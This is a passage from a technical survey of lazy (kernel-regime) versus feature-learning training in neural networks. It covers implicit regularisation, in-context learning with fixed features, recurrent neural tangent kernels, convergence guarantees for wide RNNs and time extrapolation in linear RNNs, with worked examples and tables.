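When α is large, a tiny s is enough to fit the example. The exponentials are almost linear over such a short range, so βᵢ is about 4α²xᵢs and the coefficients are in the same ratio as the inputs, 1 to 2. The result is (0.4, 0.8), the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. When α is tiny, s has to become large, and the exponential with the larger input grows so much faster that almost all the growth goes to β₂. The result approaches (0, 1), the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values.

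Solving the equation for four values of α gives the results in the table below. The last column shows the factor by which u₂ grows during training. The tangent feature for u₂ is 2u₂x₂, so it grows by the same factor.

| Initial weights α | Coefficients (β₁, β₂) | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Growth of u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.400, 0.800) | 0.800 | 1.200 | 1.002 times |
| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | 0.800 | 1.197 | 1.2 times |
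| 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) | 0.915 | 1.048 | 9.8 times |
| 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | 0.990 | 1.005 | 100 times |

Woodworth and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds for any number of inputs and examples. If gradient flow fits the data, it ends at the exact fit that minimises a particular function of the coefficients. This function behaves like the sum of squares for large α and like the sum of absolute values for small α.

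The model also shows that gradient descent does not always end at the nearest exact fit. At α = 0.1, gradient flow moves the weights 0.908 and produces the coefficients (0.097, 0.952). The exact fit nearest to the initial weights is 0.900 away and has the coefficients (0.028, 0.986). The distances are almost the same, but the two solutions give different predictions. Woodworth and colleagues showed that gradient flow and the nearest-fit rule agree in the limits of very large and very small α and differ in between. The claim in the closeness argument that training reaches the nearest solution is therefore exact for the linearised model but only approximate for this model.

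In the lazy regime, the solution also depends on arbitrary details of the initialisation. When all the initial weights are large but those for the first input are twice those for the second, training ends at (1, 0.5) instead of the (0.4, 0.8) reached from equal weights. With the same ratio but tiny initial weights, training still ends near (0, 1).

### Why fixed features can need more data

Which preference is better depends on the task. Minimising the sum of squared coefficients spreads the prediction over all the inputs, which is sensible if they all matter a little. Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to set many coefficients to zero, which is better if only a few inputs matter.

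The lazy solution can need far more data than a solution that favours sparsity. Suppose the target depends on r of d independent Gaussian inputs and the labels are slightly noisy. Woodworth and colleagues explain that the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values predicts well after about r log d examples, apart from a constant factor, while the lazy solution needs a number proportional to d. With 10 relevant inputs out of 10,000, r log d is about 92.

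The lazy solution needs so many examples because the minimum-norm solution is a combination of the training inputs, so it can recover only the part of the true coefficient vector that lies in the directions those inputs span. With 1,000 random examples in 10,000 dimensions, that part contains on average a tenth of the vector's squared length. Without noise, the test error is therefore about 90% of the error from always predicting zero, even though the model fits every training example exactly.

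A different kernel could do better by giving extra weight to the 10 relevant inputs, but someone would have to know which inputs those were before seeing any labels. A network that learns features can find them from the labels. No fixed kernel is biased towards a small sum of absolute values, because that sum is not the norm of any kernel method.

Filling in the missing entries of a table is a more familiar example. In a table of film ratings, with one row per viewer and one column per film, each rating may depend on a few hidden traits of the viewer and the film. Such a table is called low-rank. A lazily trained model that multiplies two weight matrices to produce the table chooses the completion with the smallest sum of squares, which puts zero in every empty cell. To recover a d-by-d table, it must be trained on a number of entries proportional to d², the size of the whole table. A rule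 that favours low-rank tables needs about d^1.2 entries times the rank, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a 1,000-by-1,000 table of rank two, that is about 8,000 entries out of a million. In Woodworth and colleagues' experiments, training from small initial weights recovered the missing entries, although their theorem does not cover this case.

Chizat and colleagues found a similar gap with non-linear networks. They generated 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, labelled them with a network of three neurons and trained a network of 50 neurons on them. Test loss rose with the scale of the initial weights and levelled off at the loss of the linearised model. They also recorded the lowest test loss during each run, to check that the poor results did not come from training for too long.

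In a second experiment, the network was trained on a continuing supply of fresh examples, which removes overfitting as a possible cause. The lazy network still ended with a higher loss than the one with small initial weights. This suggests that the linearised model is limited in what it can express with 50 neurons. The labels depend on three particular directions, and a lazy network can only reweight the random ones it started with. Wider networks still generalised poorly under the 1/√m normalisation, but test error stayed close to zero under the 1/m normalisation.

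The same limit appears in tasks that require a network to ignore what the inputs look like. In a same-different task, a network must classify two objects as identical or different. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, compared fully connected networks in the two regimes. Networks that learned features developed representations suited to the comparison, learned efficiently and were largely insensitive to irrelevant visual details. Lazy networks were sensitive to those details and needed much more exhaustive training. A lazy network classifies a new pair by its similarity to the training pairs under a fixed kernel, so a pair of unfamiliar identical objects may resemble none of the "same" pairs in the training set.

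### Where fixed features are enough

Small tabular data sets are among the best cases for the lazy account. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019), Arora and others tested classifiers on 90 data sets from a public repository, each with at most 5,000 examples. A classifier using the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network averaged about 82% accuracy, slightly better than random forests, a strong standard method for such data, and about one point better than ordinary finite networks. With so few examples, the labels may carry too little information for a network to learn better features, and a fixed kernel avoids the variation that random initial weights cause in finite networks. However, the margins were small, and these tasks are very different from training on millions of images.

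Fine-tuning pretrained models is a different kind of success, because the features are already good when fine-tuning starts. Geiger and colleagues showed how much good features can matter. They trained a network normally, computed its tangent kernel at the end of training, and used this frozen kernel in a kernel method, which reached the same test error as the trained network. The final tangent features therefore contained everything the network had learned that helped it predict. But training had shaped those features using the labels, so the result does not show that the tangent features of a random initialisation would do as well.

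Malladi and others tested whether fine-tuning is lazy in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). They took the tangent kernel of a language model at its pretrained weights and compared its predictions with actual fine-tuning on 14 language tasks. With small training sets, the kernel came close on many tasks. In those cases it is reasonable to say that the model generalises while staying near its pretrained weights. The experiments don't show whether pretraining was lazy.

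### Learning new tasks from examples in a prompt

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to pick up a task from examples in its input without changing its parameters. Theoretical work from November 2026 showed that a kernel method can do this with fixed features, even though in-context learning seems to require learned ones.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* uses a simple family of tasks, each a list of coefficients that turns an input into a number. The model receives several input-output pairs from one task and must predict the output for a further input. It trains on many such prompts from a limited set of tasks, and the experiments test whether it can handle a task outside that set.

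A fixed rule can approximately solve tasks that multiply a number by an unknown slope, which must be inferred from examples in the prompt. Suppose the prompt shows that 1 gives 3 and −1 gives −3. Multiplying each input by its output and averaging gives the slope, 3, so the prediction for a new input of 2 is 6. Each term in this calculation is the product of an example's input, its output and the new input, so the rule is a polynomial of degree three. The same polynomial works for every slope, including slopes that never appeared in training. A kernel method whose fixed features include such products can therefore learn it.

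The theory predicts that, as the number of training prompts grows, the kernel method first learns the average of the training tasks. It then learns the degree-three component and comes close to the best possible predictions on new tasks. With still more prompts, it learns components of higher degree, which identify the particular tasks in the training set, and its predictions on new tasks get worse. In an example with 16 training tasks and seven examples per prompt, the theory agreed closely with experiments using up to 50,000 prompts. The full change to memorisation takes many more prompts, so the curves for that stage are theoretical predictions.

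This supports the claim that models with fixed features can generalise, but for a different reason from the one the closeness argument gives. The best solution for the training prompts is to recognise which training task a prompt comes from. The kernel method handles new tasks well only while it underfits, before it has learned that solution, and with enough training data it stops generalising to them.

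The theory also correctly predicted a result in transformers, the networks behind current language models, even though transformers learn features. The higher-degree components depend on statistics of the training tasks beyond their average, variances and covariances. Removing those statistics while keeping the number of tasks the same substantially delayed memorisation in transformers. The explanation may therefore also apply outside the lazy regime, although feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient, according to the study.

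That efficiency can matter a great deal when the tasks are not linear. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, studied tasks whose output is a non-linear function of the input's position along one direction. The direction changes from task to task, so the model must find it from the examples in the prompt. They compared two models, each with a single attention layer, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input. The kernel learner passes each input through fixed non-linear features and then applies attention. The feature learner applies attention to the raw inputs and then a non-linear function that it learns.

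In the limit of unlimited pretraining data and task variety, the kernel learner provably needs on the order of d^k examples in the prompt to recover the degree-k polynomial part of the target, where d is the input dimension. The feature learner needs only on the order of d examples and can then use all the parts at once. For a cubic part in 100 dimensions, ignoring constants, the kernel learner needs a million examples and the feature learner needs 100. The feature learner's advantage relies on the target having a linear part, which reveals the direction. With few training tasks and plenty of pretraining data, the kernel learner could achieve lower error than the feature learner on tasks it had already seen.

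### Networks between the two regimes

Many practical networks probably belong to neither extreme. Woodworth and colleagues studied a model in which smaller initial weights improved generalisation when few inputs mattered. However, weights that start near zero have tiny gradients, so training starts slowly. They therefore suggested using the largest initial scale that still generalises well. Their experiments with deep ReLU networks fit this suggestion, since standard initialisation schemes put the networks right at the edge of the lazy regime.

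A deeper network can benefit from feature learning without starting as close to zero. In the model with two weights per input, getting close to the smallest sum of absolute values can require an exponentially small initialisation scale α. If each coefficient is a difference of cubes or higher powers instead of squares, as in a deeper network, a polynomially small α is enough.

A single scale from lazy to rich may also hide differences between networks that both learn features. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes feature learning by the geometry of a network's internal responses. The responses to pictures of cats, for example, form one cloud of points, and the responses to dogs form another. Training makes the clouds easier to separate, for instance by shrinking them or moving them apart. The paper measures how efficiently a layer's responses keep the clouds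 separate, a quantity known as manifold capacity, and uses the shapes of the clouds to explain changes in that capacity. These measures describe how training changed the features, whereas the change in the tangent kernel mainly records how much they changed. The researchers hope to extend the approach to other architectures, including recurrent networks and transformers.

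## Recurrent networks: how reusing the same weights strains the linear approximation

Most of the networks discussed so far are feed-forward, meaning that a signal passes through each layer once. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence, such as a sentence or a temperature record, one element at a time and applies the same weights at every step. Any change to those weights affects the output again at each step, so the linearised model has to remain accurate through all the repetitions.

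### The update equation and its derivative

The simplest type is the Elman network. It stores what it has read in a list of numbers, the hidden state, and at time step t it updates this state by the rule

h(t) = φ(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b)

Here x(t) is the input at step t, and φ is a fixed non-linear function that acts on each unit. The transition matrix W multiplies the previous state, U multiplies the input, and b is a list of constants. After T steps, the output is y = V h(T). The number of parameters does not depend on the length of the sequence.

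Suppose training changes W by a small amount ΔW. The state at step t then changes for two reasons: the new weights act on the previous state, and the previous state has already changed. Following both effects through the sequence gives

Δy ≈ V · Σₜ J(T) J(T−1) ⋯ J(t+1) D(t) ΔW h(t−1)

The sum has one term for each time step. D(t) is the diagonal matrix of the slopes of φ at step t, and J(t) = D(t)W is the Jacobian of that step, which measures how strongly each unit of h(t) responds to each unit of h(t−1). The term for step t contains T − t Jacobians, because the change made at that step passes through all the later steps before it reaches the output.

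If each Jacobian shrinks a signal to 0.9 times its size, 100 of them shrink it to about 0.00003 times its size. Early inputs then have almost no influence on how training adjusts the weights, which is the vanishing gradient problem. If each Jacobian instead enlarges the signal 1.1 times, 100 of them enlarge it about 14,000 times. Gradients then explode, and one ordinary training step can move the weights far from where they were. Deep feed-forward networks also multiply many Jacobians, but each layer has its own weights, so one layer can offset another. An RNN multiplies by the same W every time, so a slight enlargement compounds.

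### One weight applied T times

The smallest example is an RNN with one unit, no inputs, no non-linear function and a starting state of 1. Each step multiplies the state by the weight w, so the output is y = w^T. Its slope at w = 1 is T, so the linearised model is 1 + T(w − 1). The table shows what happens when w moves from 1 to 1.01.

| Time steps T | Linear estimate | True output | Growth of the slope |
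|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.105 | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 2 | 2.70 | 2.7 times |
| 500 | 6 | about 145 | 143 times |

The displacement is 0.01 in every row, but the linear estimate is accurate over 10 steps and badly wrong over 500. When w is 0.99, the true output after 500 steps is 0.007, while the linear estimate is −4, which is impossible for a product of positive numbers. For small displacements, the true output is close to e^z, where z = T(w − 1), and the linear estimate is 1 + z. The accuracy therefore depends on the displacement multiplied by the number of steps.

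The laziness criterion κ hardly changes with sequence length T. The second derivative at w = 1 is T(T − 1), so κ equals the distance to the target times (1 − 1/T). If the only task is to raise the output at one length from 1 to 1.1, a longer sequence needs a proportionally smaller change in w, and the linear estimate is about equally good at every length.

In a recurrent network that multiplies its state by the same weight w at every step, an initial state of 1 becomes w^T after T steps. Fitting a short sequence can greatly change the output on a long one. Starting from w = 1, fitting a target of 1.105 at 10 steps moves w to 1.01, which raises the output at 500 steps from 1 to 145. The learning rate must also work for every length. With a loss of half the squared error, gradient descent near w = 1 is stable only if the learning rate is below 2/T², which is 0.02 for 10 steps and 0.000008 for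 500.

Sharing weights also makes displacement a misleading measure. If each of the 500 steps had its own weight and all of them moved from 1 to 1.01, the output would be the same as with one shared weight, but the displacement would be 0.22 instead of 0.01.

### The recurrent tangent kernel

An RNN with many units and random weights behaves more regularly than this example. Alemohammad, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The Recurrent Neural Tangent Kernel*, derived the kernel of an infinitely wide RNN. For one recurrent layer, and two sequences x and x′ of which x′ is longer by τ steps, it is

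Θ(x, x′) = K + Σₜ G(t, t+τ) · S(t, t+τ)

S measures how similar the units' total inputs are at step t of the shorter sequence and step t + τ of the longer one. G measures how similarly the output responds to a change at those two steps, and K is the similarity of the two outputs before training. The formula aligns the two sequences at their last steps.

If φ is linear, all the initial variances are 1 and the constants b are left out, then G is 1 at every step and S is a running sum of products of aligned inputs. For the sequences (1, 2) and (3, 1, 2), the formula pairs 1 with 1 and 2 with 2. S is 1 after the first pair and 1 + 4 = 5 after the second, K is also 5, and the kernel value is 1 + 5 + 5 = 11. The 3 has no partner, so it doesn't affect the result, though with a ReLU it would have an indirect effect through the size of the longer sequence's state. Ordinary kernels compare only lists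 of equal length, so their users have to pad the shorter sequence, usually with zeros.

Alemohammad and colleagues proved that, for sequences of equal length, an RNN with separate weights at every time step has the same kernel as one that reuses its weights. The derivative with respect to a shared W is a sum of T terms, so the inner product of two such derivatives contains T² products. In an infinitely wide random network, the products that pair different steps average to zero, leaving the T products that separate weights would produce. Reusing the weights therefore doesn't change the average predictions on sequences of one length in the infinitely wide lazy limit. The one-weight example has no such randomness to average over, so its kernel is T² with a shared weight and T with separate ones.

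Alemohammad and colleagues also proved that the kernel stays nearly fixed during training under gradient flow. With n units per layer, the change in the kernel matrix and the weights' displacement divided by √n are both of order 1/√n. The result assumes that the training sequences, and hence their lengths, stay fixed as n grows.

Signals in the kernel can also explode or vanish, depending on the initial scale of the recurrent weights, σ. When both inputs to a ReLU network's kernel are the same sequence, G is multiplied by σ²/2 for each step back in time. This factor is 1 at σ = √2. Lowering σ by 5% from there shrinks G to about 0.00004 of its value over 100 steps, and raising it by 5% increases G about 17,000 times. In simulations with random sequences of 100 steps, small decreases in σ made the ReLU kernel overly sensitive to the last inputs, and small increases made it overly sensitive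 to the first.

Alemohammad and colleagues tested the kernel on 56 time-series data sets, choosing only those with fewer than 1,000 training examples and sequences shorter than 1,000 steps. They used each kernel in a support vector machine, a standard classifier that works with any kernel, and compared the results with those of trained finite-width RNNs. One of these was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), an RNN with extra learned units that control how much of the state each step keeps.

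| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recurrent tangent kernel | 80.15% |
| Gaussian (radial basis function) kernel | 78.15% |
| Tangent kernel of a fully connected network | 77.74% |
| Polynomial kernel | 77.69% |
| Trained GRU | 69.50% |
| Trained simple RNN, identity initialisation | 63.08% |
| Trained simple RNN, Gaussian initialisation | 55.98% |

This is good evidence that a lazily trained RNN can generalise on small data sets. It is weaker evidence about RNNs in general, because the finite networks probably had too little data to train well, as Alemohammad and colleagues acknowledge. The averages also hide large differences. On a data set called Coffee the kernel scored 100% and the GRU 57%, while on Two Patterns the GRU scored 100% and the kernel 94%. The recurrent kernel beat kernels that don't account for time by only two to three points.

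The recurrent kernel did better on sequences of unequal length. Alemohammad and colleagues took 20 training segments of random length from a noisy sine wave and predicted the next value of other segments. The recurrent kernel beat the other kernels, and its lead grew as the lengths became more varied. It was also the best kernel on Google's share price, but repeating the previous day's price as the prediction beat all the kernels.

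In a follow-up, *Enhanced Recurrent Neural Tangent Kernels for Non-Time-Series Data*, Alemohammad, Balestriero and colleagues (2020) derived kernels for RNNs that read the input in both directions or add up the outputs of all steps. These kernels outperformed a range of baselines on 90 data sets that are not time series. This suggests that they are good general measures of similarity, and it raises doubts about whether the earlier kernel's success has much to do with time.

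Qiu, Huang and Yin (2022), in *Beyond Double Ascent via Recurrent Neural Tangent Kernel in Sequential Recommendation*, used the kernel to predict which product or film a user would choose next. They first trained RNNs with 2 to 4,096 units on four data sets. As width increased, recommendation quality rose, fell and rose again, which corresponds to double descent in test error. The kernel, which stands in for an infinitely wide RNN and needs no gradient training, achieved state-of-the-art results, but this does not show that the widest trained networks were lazy.

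### Guarantees for wide RNNs near initialisation

The kernel results describe an infinitely wide network. For finite networks, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) proved in *On the Convergence Rate of Training Recurrent Neural Networks* that gradient descent and SGD can make the training error arbitrarily small. They trained only the transition matrix of a ReLU network and assumed that the first elements of any two training sequences differ by at least δ. The labels can be arbitrary, so the theorem explains how RNNs memorise but does not bound the error on new data.

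The proof has to rule out exploding and vanishing signals. With m units, the standard ReLU initialisation gives each recurrent weight a variance of 2/m. Multiplying a typical state by this weight matrix doubles the state's squared length, and the ReLU then removes half of it, so the length stays about the same from step to step. Allen-Zhu and colleagues showed that gradients stay well behaved if the transition matrix stays within a distance of order 1/√m of its initial value, up to polynomial factors. A wide enough network can fit its data without leaving this region.

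Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *Can SGD Learn Recurrent Neural Networks with Provable Generalization?*, added a guarantee for new data. Earlier generalisation bounds for RNNs grew exponentially with sequence length whenever a single step could stretch some state by a factor above 1. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this by showing that the linearised RNN has a good solution near initialisation. The rest of their proof follows the argument from closeness to initialisation, with a Rademacher bound on the generalisation error.

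The theorem covers targets that are sums of smooth functions, each of which depends on a single element of the sequence and can differ by position. One matrix W can learn all of these functions because the hidden state differs from step to step even when the input is the same, so a change to W has a different effect at each step.

Such sums cannot represent interactions between elements. For example, no sum f(a) + g(b) is 1 when exactly one of the bits a and b is 1 and 0 otherwise. The sum's values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1), and so do its values at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The target's values add up to 0 for the first pair of inputs and 2 for the second.

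In *Learning and Generalization in RNNs* (2021), Panigrahi and Goyal removed this restriction. They pointed out that a key step in the earlier proof shows the RNN learning to ignore its hidden state, which is what distinguishes it from a feed-forward network. Their proof instead recovers information about past elements from the state. It covers targets that a one-hidden-layer network can compute from the whole sequence, including parity (whether the number of 1s is odd). The inputs must first be scaled down, because otherwise the error bound grows exponentially with sequence length.

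In *On the Provable Generalization of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2021) dropped the scaling for sums of single-element functions, and the number of examples needed grows almost polynomially with sequence length. They also covered functions of N chosen elements. According to Panigrahi and Goyal, the complexity of learning these functions grows exponentially with N or with the distance between the first and last chosen elements, whichever is smaller.

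All these theorems require very wide networks. Cayci and Eryilmaz (2024), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that the 2018 result requires a width that grows as a power of the number of training examples, with exponents as large as 100. They reduced this to logarithmic growth by restricting the targets to functions that the infinitely wide linearised RNN can produce with bounded weight movements, whereas the 2018 theorem allows any labels. Their result also covers only training error and assumes a smooth φ and a diagonal transition matrix, in which each unit feeds back only to itself.

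Their analysis identifies a cut-off in the size of the recurrent weights. Let α be their initial size and σ₁ the steepest slope of φ, which is 1 for the common function tanh. The bounds contain the sum 1 + z + z² + …, with one term per time step, where z is roughly ασ₁. This sum never exceeds 10 when z = 0.9, but reaches about 138,000 after 100 steps when z = 1.1.

Training can push a network across the cut-off. If α is 0.95 and training moves each recurrent weight by up to 1/√m, the largest possible weight is 1.05 with 100 units but 0.96 with 10,000.

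| Theorem | Guarantee | Targets covered | Required width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Small training error | Any labels | Polynomial in length, number of examples and 1/δ |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Small error on new data | Sums of smooth functions of single elements | Polynomial in length for polynomials of fixed degree, almost polynomial for functions such as tanh |
| Panigrahi and Goyal | Small error on new data | One-hidden-layer networks applied to the whole sequence | Polynomial in length and in the complexity of the target |
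| Cayci and Eryilmaz | Small training error | Functions of the linearised RNN with bounded weight movements | Logarithmic in number of examples; polynomial in length below the cut-off, exponential above it |

### Which grows first, width or length

Each of these theorems fixes the sequence length and then requires enough units. The order matters, and a wider version of the one-weight example shows why. It has m units, each with its own recurrent weight starting at 1. The output is the sum of half the units minus the sum of the other half, divided by √m, so it starts at zero. Raising the weights in the first half by 1/√m and lowering those in the second half by the same amount moves the weight vector a distance of 1 at every width, as is typical of lazy training. The linearised output is then T. The table gives the true output divided by the linearised one.

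| Units m | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.12 | 689 | about 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10,000 | 1.001 | 1.17 | 14.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00001 | 1.002 | 1.04 |

When the sequence length is fixed, the ratio approaches 1 as units are added, so the linear approximation holds. It fails if the width is fixed and the sequence gets longer, because the ratio then grows without limit. In this example the error depends on T/√m, so a sequence ten times as long needs a hundred times as many units for the same accuracy.

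Cayci and Eryilmaz's bound on the linearisation error has a similar structure. It is the squared displacement divided by √m, multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of steps. Above the cut-off, that factor grows exponentially, so the width needed to keep the bound small does too. The example above shows that the linear model can fail, which an upper bound alone cannot prove.

Weight sharing makes the error of the linear approximation harder to control. In a two-layer feed-forward network, a neuron's total input is linear in its weights, so the only curvature comes from the activation function φ. In an RNN, a unit's total input at step t already contains the effects of the same weights at all earlier steps, so it is a strongly curved function of those weights.

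Below the cut-off, the factor stays bounded and the linear model can remain accurate at any length. However, each step shrinks the influence of earlier inputs, which biases the network towards short memory. Without this shrinking, a bounded φ such as tanh prevents the output from growing without limit, but a small change in W can still abruptly alter the network's long-run behaviour.

### The mean-field limit

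Wide RNNs can also have a limit in which training is not lazy. In *Global Optimality of Elman-type RNNs in the Mean-Field Regime*, Agazzi, Lu and Mukherjee (2023) used the mean-field normalisation, which divides sums over the n units by n instead of √n and allows the tangent features to change. They proved that the training of a wide RNN closely follows that of an infinitely wide one for any fixed training time, and that if the infinitely wide RNN's training converges, it reaches zero loss.

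The loss in this theorem is an average over the whole data distribution, so zero loss means perfect predictions on new sequences from that distribution. The theorem does not establish how many examples a finite training set would need. It assumes that the target depends only on a fixed number L of past steps. The constants in the comparison between finite and infinite width depend on L, so the mean-field limit also fixes the length before the width grows. Gradient flow removes exploding gradients as a practical problem because its training steps are infinitely small.

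The theorem's most restrictive assumption is that the initial weights are more varied than the usual independent random weights. If the recurrent weights are independent with mean zero, the sum of n terms that each unit receives from the previous state is typically about √n in size. Dividing by n leaves 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 units. The influence of an input two steps back is smaller again by the same factor, and in the infinite limit past inputs have no influence. The lazy normalisation divides by √n instead, which keeps the signal at the same size.

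Agazzi and colleagues ran simulations in which an RNN with 1,000 units learned to imitate one with 15 units on sequences of length 10. They drew the initial weights independently, so the optimality theorem does not apply to these simulations. They suggest that better-chosen constants, such as the b in the update equation, might supply the missing variety at each step. They leave gated networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory) to future work.

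## Memory and extrapolation to longer sequences

The guarantees for wide RNNs assume a fixed training sequence length, but RNNs are often trained on short sequences and then run on longer ones. Accuracy on the longer sequences, called time extrapolation, depends on how the network handles inputs from further back than any in training. Classical generalisation bounds do not cover this case because they assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. In linear RNNs, which omit the non-linear function φ, time extrapolation can be analysed exactly.

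### The impulse response

A linear RNN with one input and one output per step follows the equations

h(t) = A h(t−1) + B x(t),  y(t) = C h(t)

where A is the transition matrix, B holds the input weights and C the output weights. The state h has d entries and starts at zero. If the input is 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards, the outputs are CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. This list is the network's impulse response. Its entry at lag j, CAʲB, measures how strongly an input affects the output j steps later. The output for any input sequence is

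y(t) = Σⱼ CAʲB · x(t−j)

A linear RNN with a single unit, A = 0.5 and B = C = 1 has the impulse response 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Given the inputs 2 and 3, its output at the second step is 3 + 0.5 · 2 = 4. Two linear RNNs with the same impulse response give the same outputs on every sequence, even if their weights differ.

Suppose a "teacher" RNN supplies the target for the last step of each sequence of length k, and the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared error of the trained "student" network is then the sum of the squared differences between the first k entries of the two networks' impulse responses, which cover lags 0 to k−1. A student with more than k states can match these entries exactly and still respond almost arbitrarily at lag k, so even unlimited data of length k does not determine how it will behave on longer sequences.

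### Short memory in the lazy regime

Emami, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs*, worked out what lazy training does to the impulse response. They let the number of units n grow without limit while the sequence length stays fixed. The initial weights are independent random numbers with variances ν_A, ν_B and ν_C, and the transition matrix is divided by √n. They proved that gradient descent then trains the RNN exactly as it would train a convolution, a model with a separate coefficient for each lag. The coefficient for lag j is a trainable parameter multiplied by √ρⱼ, where

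ρⱼ = jν_Bν_Cν_A^(j−1) + ν_Cν_A^j + ν_Bν_A^j

The first term comes from training the transition matrix, which appears j times in CAʲB. The other two come from training the input weights and the output weights.

The spectral radius of A (its largest absolute eigenvalue) is √ν_A. It must be below 1, or bounded inputs could produce outputs that grow without limit. So ν_A is also below 1, and ρⱼ eventually shrinks exponentially with the lag. The table gives ρⱼ for ν_B = ν_C = 1.

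| Lag j | ρⱼ for ν_A = 0.3 | ρⱼ for ν_A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 2.9 |
| 50 | about 10⁻²⁴ | 0.30 |

Raising the response at lag j by 1, and changing nothing else, requires moving the parameters a distance of 1/√ρⱼ. When ν_A is 0.3, this distance is 0.7 at lag 0 and 69 at lag 10, so the solution nearest the initialisation relies on recent inputs wherever they can fit the data. When ν_A is 0.9, the weights ρⱼ rise for about ten lags before they fall, and the bias towards short memory appears only at longer lags. Emami and colleagues also proved that the change at lag j after t gradient steps is at most proportional to tρⱼ, so the number of steps needed to learn a long delay grows exponentially with the delay.

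Because the equivalent convolution has a separate parameter for each lag, training on sequences of length k leaves the response at lag k and later at its random initial value, which is close to zero for long lags. If the teacher's response at lag j is 0.99ʲ and the training sequences have 20 elements, the correct response at lag 20 is 0.82, while the lazy student's is nearly 0. The lazy student therefore extrapolates well only if the teacher's response has already decayed to near zero within the training length.

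In an experiment with 1,000 hidden units, the training curves of the RNN and its weighted convolution coincided. When the task was to reproduce delayed signals, the test error of both models rose with the delay, while an unweighted convolution did about equally well at every delay.

A preference for short memory can also help. Emami and colleagues used the activity of 52 neurons to predict a macaque's hand movements in a reaching task. The table gives the share of the variation in each direction of movement that each model explained on test data.

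| Training data and direction | Linear RNN | Unweighted convolution |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 minutes, x | 0.604 | 0.586 |
| 4.5 minutes, y | 0.426 | 0.392 |
| 51 minutes, x | 0.646 | 0.657 |
| 51 minutes, y | 0.591 | 0.603 |

The bias reduced the effect of noise when there was little data, but slightly hurt performance with the full recording. The differences are small and come from one recording, but they fit the theory's prediction that a lazy RNN does well when recent inputs carry most of the information.

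### Fitting every training length and failing beyond it

Outside the lazy regime, the same transition matrix shapes the response at every lag, so training on short sequences can improve or worsen the response at long ones. *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation* (Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues, 2022) studies the simplest teacher, whose output is the latest input multiplied by a constant, so its impulse response is that constant followed by zeros.

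The counterexample is a student that works like a ring of d slots. Each input enters the first slot and moves forward one slot per step, and the output depends only on the first slot. With 30 slots, the student is exactly right on every sequence of up to 30 elements. At the 31st step, the first input returns to the first slot and the output is wrong. Training on sequences of five elements therefore cannot distinguish this student from a correct one.

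The problem arises only in over-parameterised students. If the training sequences are longer than the number of states d, every exact fit extrapolates, because each power of the d-by-d matrix A from Aᵈ onwards is a linear combination of lower powers. A response that is zero at lags 1 to d is therefore zero at all later lags.

For shorter training sequences, Cohen-Karlik and colleagues proved that the initialisation can rule out solutions that fit the training data but fail on longer sequences. Suppose that A is symmetric at initialisation, that B equals C transposed (the same numbers written as a column), and that the teacher's constant is positive. Gradient descent preserves both symmetries. The response at lag 2 is then Σᵢ uᵢ²λᵢ², where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of A and uᵢ is the component of B along eigenvector i. No term can be negative, so if the sum is zero, either uᵢ or λᵢ is zero for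 every i. The response is then zero at every lag from 1 onwards. Sequences of three elements are enough for this argument.

The result assumes that gradient descent reaches an exact fit. A nearly exact fit can extrapolate badly. Suppose the student has an eigenvalue of 2 in a direction that contributes only 0.001 to the response at lag 0. With training sequences of three elements, the squared error is about 0.00002, but the response at lag 20 is 0.001 · 2²⁰, or about 1,000 instead of 0.

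In the experiments, linear RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs with 30 units and ordinary, non-symmetric random initial weights were trained on sequences of five elements and stayed accurate on sequences of up to 15. To confirm that the networks could also learn solutions that do not extrapolate, the researchers trained some with deliberately wrong targets for the later steps. These networks fitted the training length equally well but failed beyond it. The trained transition matrices were far from zero, so the networks had not simply learned to ignore earlier inputs.

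### Recovering a long memory from short sequences

A teacher without memory leaves open whether gradient descent merely favours forgetting. In a second paper, Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets*, gave the teacher a state of dimension d̂. They again required symmetric transition matrices and B equal to C transposed, a condition they call balance, for both teacher and student. Their main theorem covers the case

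d > k > 2d̂

where d is the student's state dimension and k the training length. If gradient flow from a balanced start reaches zero loss, the student's impulse response equals the teacher's at every lag, however large d is.

The proof interprets the impulse response in terms of probability. For a balanced student, CAʲB = Σᵢ uᵢ²λᵢʲ. After rescaling so that the response at lag 0 is 1, the uᵢ² are non-negative and sum to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. The response at lag j is then the average of λʲ, or j-th moment, of a random variable that takes the value λᵢ with probability uᵢ². The teacher defines such a variable with at most d̂ values. By a known theorem, no variable with a different distribution, even one with more values, has the same first 2d̂ moments. Training on more than 2d̂ elements fixes those moments, so the student's variable must have the same distribution as the teacher's.

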